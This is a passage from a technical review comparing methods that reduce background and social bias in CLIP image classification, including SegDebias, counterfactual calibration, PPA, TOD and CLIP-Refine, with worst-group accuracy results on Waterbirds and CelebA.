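Ye and colleagues argue that a shortcut makes the wrong class score nearly as high as the right one, so a template with less bias should separate them more. This holds when the object still affects the scores more than the background does. But their theorem describes the opposite case, in which the background gives the wrong class a high probability and the right class almost none, so the shortcut itself makes the spread wide.

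Suppose the image shows a landbird over water. In one template, the bird favours "landbird" by 0.03 and the water favours "waterbird" by 0.01, so the right label leads by 0.02. In a second template, the bird favours "landbird" by 0.02 and the water favours "waterbird" by 0.06, so the wrong label leads by 0.04. SAGE picks the second because its spread is wider. A wide spread indicates the right answer if the templates differ mainly in how clearly they express the class, but a shortcut if they differ mainly in how much the background affects them. The score is the same whichever label leads, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. With more than two classes, it also depends on the least similar class, which doesn't affect which label is chosen.

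The choice of template also depends less on the image than one might expect. With two classes, the spread cannot exceed the distance between the two prompts, so templates whose class prompts lie far apart have an advantage on every image. Ye and colleagues report that one template dominated the choices within each dataset.

On CelebA, templates with a wider spread did tend to have higher worst-group accuracy with all five models tested. The results on Waterbirds are less consistent:

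| Prompt | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 27.6% | 88.6% | 41.0% | 88.7% |
| Random template | 39.6% | 92.1% | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| All 80 templates | 33.3% | 93.2% | 48.4% | 92.7% |
| SAGE | 47.8% | 90.2% | 41.3% | 91.5% |

With ViT-L/14, replacing the original prompt with a random template accounted for more than half of SAGE's gain. With ResNet-50, a random template did better than SAGE on the worst group.

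### SegDebias: neutralising the background

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, change the picture itself. For Waterbirds, one model finds a box around the bird and a second traces its outline. SegDebias hides the bird and alters the remaining pixels until the background is equally similar to every class prompt, by minimising

$$\sum_{c<c'}\big(b\cdot t_c-b\cdot t_{c'}\big)^2$$

where b is the embedding of the altered background. It stops when the similarities differ by less than 0.001, puts the bird back, and classifies the whole picture. The user must name the object to keep, but not the bias. The alteration takes under 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre GPU.

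A background that is neutral on its own can still bias the result once the bird is added back, because CLIP processes the two together. Still, the optimisation seems to help. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 56.5% for the bird alone, 64.3% for the bird on random noise and 71.6% for the full method. Another version that filled the background with noise reached only 33.9%, so even a meaningless background can favour a class.

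If the outline leaves out the bird's feet or beak, SegDebias alters useful evidence, and if it includes some water, SegDebias leaves that water unchanged. Wu and Cai did not measure how often these errors happen. With smaller CLIP models, the correction raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. For ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4% while average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.8%. For ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.5% to 50.2% while average accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. Poor outlines alone can't explain the lower averages, because the outlines do not depend on the CLIP model and the correction raised average accuracy for ViT-L/14.

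The method is also harder to apply when the object and the attribute overlap. On CelebA, SegDebias keeps the hair and neutralises the rest, but a hairstyle can itself suggest a gender.

### Counterfactual calibration

Peng and colleagues separate the object from its background inside the embedding, without a segmentation model. CLIP's ViT image encoders divide a picture into patches, and the final embedding is largely a sum of contributions from them. Let u_j be the contribution of patch j. If a patch resembles none of the classes, the method gives it a high background weight:

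$$w_j=1-\max_c\sigma\big(S(u_j,t_c)\big),\qquad b=\frac{\sum_j w_ju_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here S is CLIP's similarity score, σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and b is an estimate of the background's embedding. The object's embedding o is a similar average that gives more weight to patches resembling a class.

The first correction subtracts the background's score from the image's score:

$$S(x,t_c)-\kappa\,S(b,t_c)$$

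where κ sets the strength. This resembles UMFC's subtraction of a cluster mean, but the estimate comes from the image's own patches. It keeps any part of the score that arises from the object and background together, such as a boat looking more like a boat on water.

The second correction asks how the object would score elsewhere. It mixes o with the embedding z_m of another scene, subtracts that scene's own score, and averages over many scenes. The scenes can come from a separate photo collection, from other images in the batch or from written descriptions. The final score is a weighted average of the two corrections. If the mixture is αo + (1 − α)z_m, its corrected score before rescaling is

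$$\alpha\,o\cdot t_c+(1-\alpha-\kappa)\,z_m\cdot t_c$$

If κ = 1 − α, the new scene cancels out and the mixture scores only the object, so the choice of scenes can matter only through rescaling. For other values of κ, the scenes also add a preference for some classes. In practice, the choice does matter. When Peng and colleagues used random vectors instead of scenes, ViT-B/16's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 77.2% to 59.9%, while real scenes raised it to between 85.4% and 89.5%.

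The best source of scenes varied between models. These are the results on Waterbirds, as worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy:

| Scenes | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 34.6% / 64.9% | 50.9% / 77.2% | 52.5% / 75.7% |
| Photo collection | 79.2% / 80.0% | 70.9% / 86.4% | 82.1% / 91.1% |
| Other images in the batch | 71.8% / 81.9% | 82.7% / 85.4% | 85.7% / 90.7% |
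| Written descriptions | 65.7% / 83.7% | 67.1% / 89.5% | 80.8% / 91.9% |

All three versions help a lot, but a user without labelled test images could not tell which to choose.

The method separates object from background using the same associations it is meant to correct. If CLIP rates a patch of water as similar to "waterbird", the patch gets a low background weight and counts as part of the bird. This may be one reason the method helped less on UrbanCars. With written descriptions, it raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 63.1% to 71.9%, but accuracy on cars with misleading backgrounds rose only from 37.2% to 48.0%, still below the 50% expected by chance with two classes.

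### Results with ViT-L/14

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. The uncorrected Waterbirds baselines differ by up to 25 points in worst-group accuracy, so the final scores alone are not enough to rank the methods.

| Method and study | Waterbirds, uncorrected | Waterbirds, corrected | CelebA, uncorrected | CelebA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIE, Lu and colleagues | 31.9% / 83.7% | 78.8% / 84.1% | 73.4% / 81.2% | 84.6% / 86.2% |
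| TIE*, Lu and colleagues | 31.9% / 83.7% | 61.6% / 79.0% | 73.4% / 81.2% | 82.0% / 84.3% |
| TIE*, Ye and colleagues | 27.6% / 88.6% | 39.1% / 87.6% | 74.0% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 88.2% |
| DAT, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% / 83.7% | 83.3% / 89.6% | 73.4% / 81.2% | 84.9% / 86.5% |
| DAT*, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% / 83.7% | 79.8% / 87.9% | 73.4% / 81.2% | 84.9% / 86.5% |
| SAGE, Ye and colleagues | 27.6% / 88.6% | 47.8% / 90.2% | 74.0% / 80.5% | 83.9% / 85.7% |
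| SegDebias, Wu and Cai | 45.3% / 84.4% | 71.6% / 88.2% | 72.8% / 87.6% | 81.6% / 85.1% |
| Counterfactual calibration with batch scenes, Peng and colleagues | 52.5% / 75.7% | 85.7% / 90.7% | – | – |

TIE* gained 30 points on the worst group of Waterbirds in its original study but only 11.5 in the rerun. On CelebA, the two studies agree much more closely, and guessing the attribute lowers TIE's score by less than three points. One likely reason is that CLIP recognises gender in a portrait more reliably than the type of background behind a bird.

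On CelebA, all the methods scored within four points of each other on the worst group, including SAGE, which only changes the prompt. On Waterbirds, only counterfactual calibration beat the 83.6% that Rubinstein and colleagues reached with species names alone.

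## What retraining achieves, and how to compare it fairly

In 2022, a small network trained on thousands of labelled bird photographs raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.9% with ViT-L/14, about one percentage point above the best per-image correction. But most test-time methods don't use class labels. Other retraining methods target the modality gap (xNCE), mixed search (Trident) or visual style (CLIP-DCA).

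### Adapters and linear classifiers

The 2022 network is a contrastive adapter by Michael Zhang and Christopher Ré. Its two layers take CLIP's embeddings and output corrected ones, while CLIP stays frozen. Training moves the embeddings of same-class images from different groups closer together. It needs no background labels for the training images, because it uses CLIP's mistakes to estimate which images belong to the minority groups.

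Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, find the minority groups more accurately. Their method, PPA, has four steps:

1. Project the class prompts out of the image embeddings and train a linear classifier to predict the class from what remains, which is mostly background.
2. Treat the training images that this classifier gets wrong as the minority group of their class.
3. Train a second linear classifier to predict the group, correcting for group size.
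4. Add up the weights of the groups in each class to get one set of weights per class.

The first step removes the class and keeps the bias, which is the reverse of Chuang and colleagues' projection. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this step found 80.4% of the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 46.4% for the contrastive adapter's approach.

The third step minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h_g+\tau\log\beta_g)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(h_{g'}+\tau\log\beta_{g'})}$$

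where h_g is the score of the image's group, β_g is that group's share of the training images and τ is the strength of the correction. The added term lowers the scores of rare groups during training, so the classifier learns to score them higher. PPA then drops the term, and the rare groups keep their advantage.

Zhu and colleagues present the sum in the last step as the best rule for equally weighted groups, but it is not always the best. The best rule divides each group's probability by the group's size and adds the results, whereas adding scores multiplies these corrected probabilities. Suppose the corrected probabilities are 0.50 and 0.02 for the two waterbird groups and 0.20 and 0.20 for the two landbird groups. Adding them favours "waterbird", 0.52 to 0.40, while multiplying them favours "landbird", 0.04 to 0.01.

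The experiments are stronger evidence for PPA. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 11.9% for an ordinary linear classifier, 70.0% with the size correction alone, and 91.1% with the projection added. With true group labels, it was 91.5%. PPA trains 4,096 parameters on this model, compared with CLIP's 25.6 million.

### Training on generated captions

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, replace the training images with text. GPT-4o writes 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, water scenes and land scenes. Their method, TOD, combines these at random into 10,000 captions, with equal numbers for each bird and background. It then tunes the class prompts to classify the captions and uses the tuned prompts to classify images.

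A caption usually contains the name of its class, so the prompts can succeed by matching words. To make the task harder, TOD predicts the bird and the background together. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 80.0% to 85.3% with ViT-L/14. The reported gain on Waterbirds is larger, from 71.5% to 87.8%, but the 71.5% may be a copying error, because the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap appear for ResNet-50.

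The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy for ViT-L/14. Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) uses true group labels to give more weight to groups with a high loss.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 65.9% / 97.6% | 28.3% / 94.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% / 96.2% | 84.6% / 90.4% |
| PPA | 87.2% / 94.6% | 90.4% / 91.0% |
| TOD | 87.8% / 88.8% | 85.3% / 86.5% |
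| Group DRO | 90.8% / 96.4% | 88.3% / 91.2% |

Among the methods in the table that need no group labels on training images, TOD has the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but its average accuracy is 7.4 points below the contrastive adapter's. TOD still uses some images, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images.

In a stricter test on CelebA, they balanced the captions for an attribute chosen at random and selected the settings by average accuracy. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.9% to between 80.7% and 86.7%, depending on the attribute. Balancing gender, the actual bias, gave the highest figure, but the other four attributes still averaged 83.5%, so the gain does not depend entirely on knowing the bias.

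The adapter, PPA and TOD each produce a classifier for one task and leave CLIP's weights unchanged, so they do not worsen CLIP's performance on other tasks. However, a user has to train again for each new task.

### Removing social bias from images and text

A correction meant for general use should preserve CLIP's other abilities. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that earlier methods damage these abilities by correcting images and texts unequally. In their tests, CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family, while the clearest biases in its text embeddings concerned science and race.

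One method trains a small module to estimate the biased part of an embedding, then subtracts the module's output from both image and text embeddings. The first loss trains the module to remove similar parts from an image and its matching caption. The second uses a caption with words such as "male" and "female" swapped, and trains its corrected embedding to match the same images as before the swap.

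These are the results for gender with ViT-B/16, after training on labelled faces from FairFace but not on UTKFace or FACET. The last column is the share of searches with the right image in the first five results.

| Method | FairFace MaxSkew | UTKFace MaxSkew | FACET MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.31% | 85.5% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.07% | 86.1% |
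| Joint removal | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.05% | 84.3% |

Joint removal reduced bias on all three datasets and barely affected ImageNet performance, although image search became slightly worse. The benefit does not always transfer to other models. With ViT-L/14, the same training left MaxSkew on UTKFace almost unchanged, at 0.069 compared with 0.066.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. With a plain projection, correcting both the images and the texts gives exactly the same labels as correcting the texts alone, so treating them differently cannot be what harms classification there. Removing the loss that aligns the two biases also lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. The loss mattered more for race, where removing it raised MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.353 to 0.492.

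### CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP

CLIP-Refine narrows the modality gap with one short round of extra training. Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, train both encoders once through 118,000 captioned COCO images, on a single data-centre GPU. For each pair, they draw a random vector r and add the loss

$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert x-r\rVert^2+\lVert t-r\rVert^2\right)$$

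One loss pulls the image and its caption towards the same random point. A second loss preserves what CLIP learned in its original training. Its target is halfway between the correct match and the original model's probabilities, so if CLIP gave the correct caption 60%, the target is 80%.

The squared distance between the mean embeddings fell by about 40%, and average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 52.7% to 54.7%. On Flickr30K, the share of text searches that returned the right image in the first five results rose from 41.0% to 49.7%. Training that instead pulled each image directly towards its caption closed 88% of the gap but lowered accuracy to 45.6%. Continuing CLIP's ordinary training on the same data also lowered accuracy, to 45.8%.

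Caption quality mattered more than the number of captions. Training on 12 million web pairs gave 52.5%, slightly worse than no extra training, but training on a filtered set of 4 million gave 60.1%.

One problem with these averages is that Yamaguchi and colleagues report only 24.0% on Caltech101 for the original model, while Sato and colleagues measured 85.7% with the same version of CLIP. The class names and labels may not have matched in the first study. Sato and colleagues still confirmed that CLIP-Refine can help. At the best training checkpoint for each of ten datasets, it corrected 6,430 wrong predictions and made 3,547 correct ones wrong. At the worst, it corrected 1,294 and made 1,630 wrong. A user would need labelled images to tell the checkpoints apart.

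AlignCLIP, introduced by Sedigheh Eslami and Gerard de Melo in 2025, instead changes CLIP's original training, which takes far more computation than one extra round of training. Sato and colleagues found that AlignCLIP also reduced the gap without lowering accuracy. They treat this result only as supporting evidence because the one public version of AlignCLIP uses a different image encoder from the models in their main comparison.

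### What "zero-shot" can include

Many methods that leave CLIP's weights unchanged are called zero-shot, even if they use labelled images from the target dataset. In an appendix, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues defend the term for their method, density-aware translation (DAT). They argue that a method is zero-shot if the model never trains on the target data, and that DAT only compares test images with a fixed reference set. They consider the comparison with TIE fair because TIE's public code also computes its shifts from the target dataset's training images.

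The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the data a user has to collect. DAT's 56 reference images per group on Waterbirds include every training photograph of a waterbird on land, and finding them all would require labelling the whole training set.

DAT and DAT* also use class labels, which TIE and TIE* do not, so part of their lead may come from this extra information.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a closer comparison. It trains only a final linear classifier, using equal numbers of labelled images from each group. Zhu and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.7% for DFR with ViT-L/14, compared with 83.3% for DAT. But Yang and colleagues list 51.9% and 65.9% for two versions of DFR with the same model, so the comparison also depends on how each study ran DFR.

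A user must also choose DAT's strength setting, λ. On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set it to 10 for DAT but 1 for DAT*. They report that DAT beat TIE over a wide range of values, which makes the choice less critical, but a user without labels could not check this on a new dataset.

### The information each method uses

The table covers the main methods as their developers tested them. "Target images" means unlabelled images from the target dataset, excluding the image the model is classifying.

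| Method | Labels | Target images | Knowledge of the bias | Extra models | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, Chuang and colleagues | None | None | Named in prompts | None | Nothing |
| RoboShot | None | None | Guessed by a language model | Language model | Nothing |
| PRISM | To choose settings | None | Guessed by a language model | Language model | A matrix, on text |
| GR-CLIP | None | Samples of images and texts | None | None | Nothing |
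| UMFC | None | A batch or stream | None | None | Nothing |
| Test-time prompt tuning | None | None | None | None | Prompt, reset after each image |
| SEraser | None | None | Region to ignore | Segmentation model (optional) | Prompt |
| TIE | Attribute of each image | To estimate the shift | Named in prompts | None | Nothing |
| TIE* | None | To estimate the shift | Named in prompts | None | Nothing |
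| DAT | Group of each reference image | None | Named in prompts | None | Nothing |
| DAT* | Class of each reference image | None | Named in prompts | None | Nothing |
| Counterfactual calibration | To choose the scenes | Optional, as scenes | None | None | Nothing |
| Contrastive adapter | Class for training, group for validation | None | Validation labels | None | Two-layer network |
| PPA | Class for training, group for validation | None | Validation labels | None | Linear classifiers |
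| TOD | Group for validation | None | Named in captions | GPT-4o | Prompt |
| Joint removal | Gender, age or race of faces | None | Named in captions | None | Small module |
| CLIP-Refine | Captions, plus ImageNet classes to set the learning rate | None | None | Copy of the original CLIP | Both encoders |

Methods with similar entries are the most comparable. For example, Chuang and colleagues' projection and TOD both rely on a named bias and train on no images, but TOD also uses a labelled validation set, which may explain part of its lead.

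### Different baselines and few datasets

Uncorrected baselines differ between these studies too. The table shows worst-group accuracy before any correction.

| Study | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 26.5% | 54.2% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 45.3% | 39.6% | 72.8% | 75.9% |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% | 35.4% | 73.4% | 69.7% |

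The studies disagree on which model is more biased on Waterbirds. Differences in prompt wording are a likely cause. On CelebA, for example, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used prompts for "dark hair" and "blonde hair", while Zhu and colleagues named the classes "not blond" and "blond". PPA's final score of 90.4% on CelebA is 63 points above Zhu and colleagues' baseline, but only 18 above Yang and colleagues'.

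Large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are also weak evidence of how a method will perform on datasets where CLIP is less biased. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. Uncorrected ViT-L/14 already reached 93.2% accuracy on the dataset's worst group. PPA raised this to 94.8%, while the contrastive adapter lowered it to 91.3%. With ResNet-50, the adapter lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.2% to 77.9%.

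PPA also gained much less over an ordinary linear classifier on two datasets with more classes. With ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points on Waterbirds, but by only 1.0 point on Living-17 and 2.5 points on BAR. Living-17 contains 17 broad animal categories, and BAR shows six human actions in different places. Zhu and colleagues had no validation set for BAR, so they could not select the model by its worst-group accuracy.

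### When minority images are scarce

Having very few minority images makes it hard to tell which correction works best. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods, including Group DRO and DFR, with only 1,000 images for training and validation on most datasets. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The models were image classifiers trained from scratch, so the methods may rank differently on CLIP.

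Delzer and Bender found that having so few validation images made choosing models and settings unreliable. If one version of a model is right on 80% of a minority group and another on 60%, the better version scores higher on two validation images only 46% of the time. The two tie 39% of the time, and the worse version scores higher the other 15%. The adapter, PPA and TOD all relied on worst-group validation accuracy in their main tests, so their published results may be hard to reproduce where minority examples are rare.

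Many of the corrections also needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to generate these labels automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop. It edits images until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This requires no group labels, but it does require a teacher that can already classify the images correctly. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, though the experiments could use an unbiased model instead. The method's lead over the others therefore comes partly from the extra information the teacher provides.
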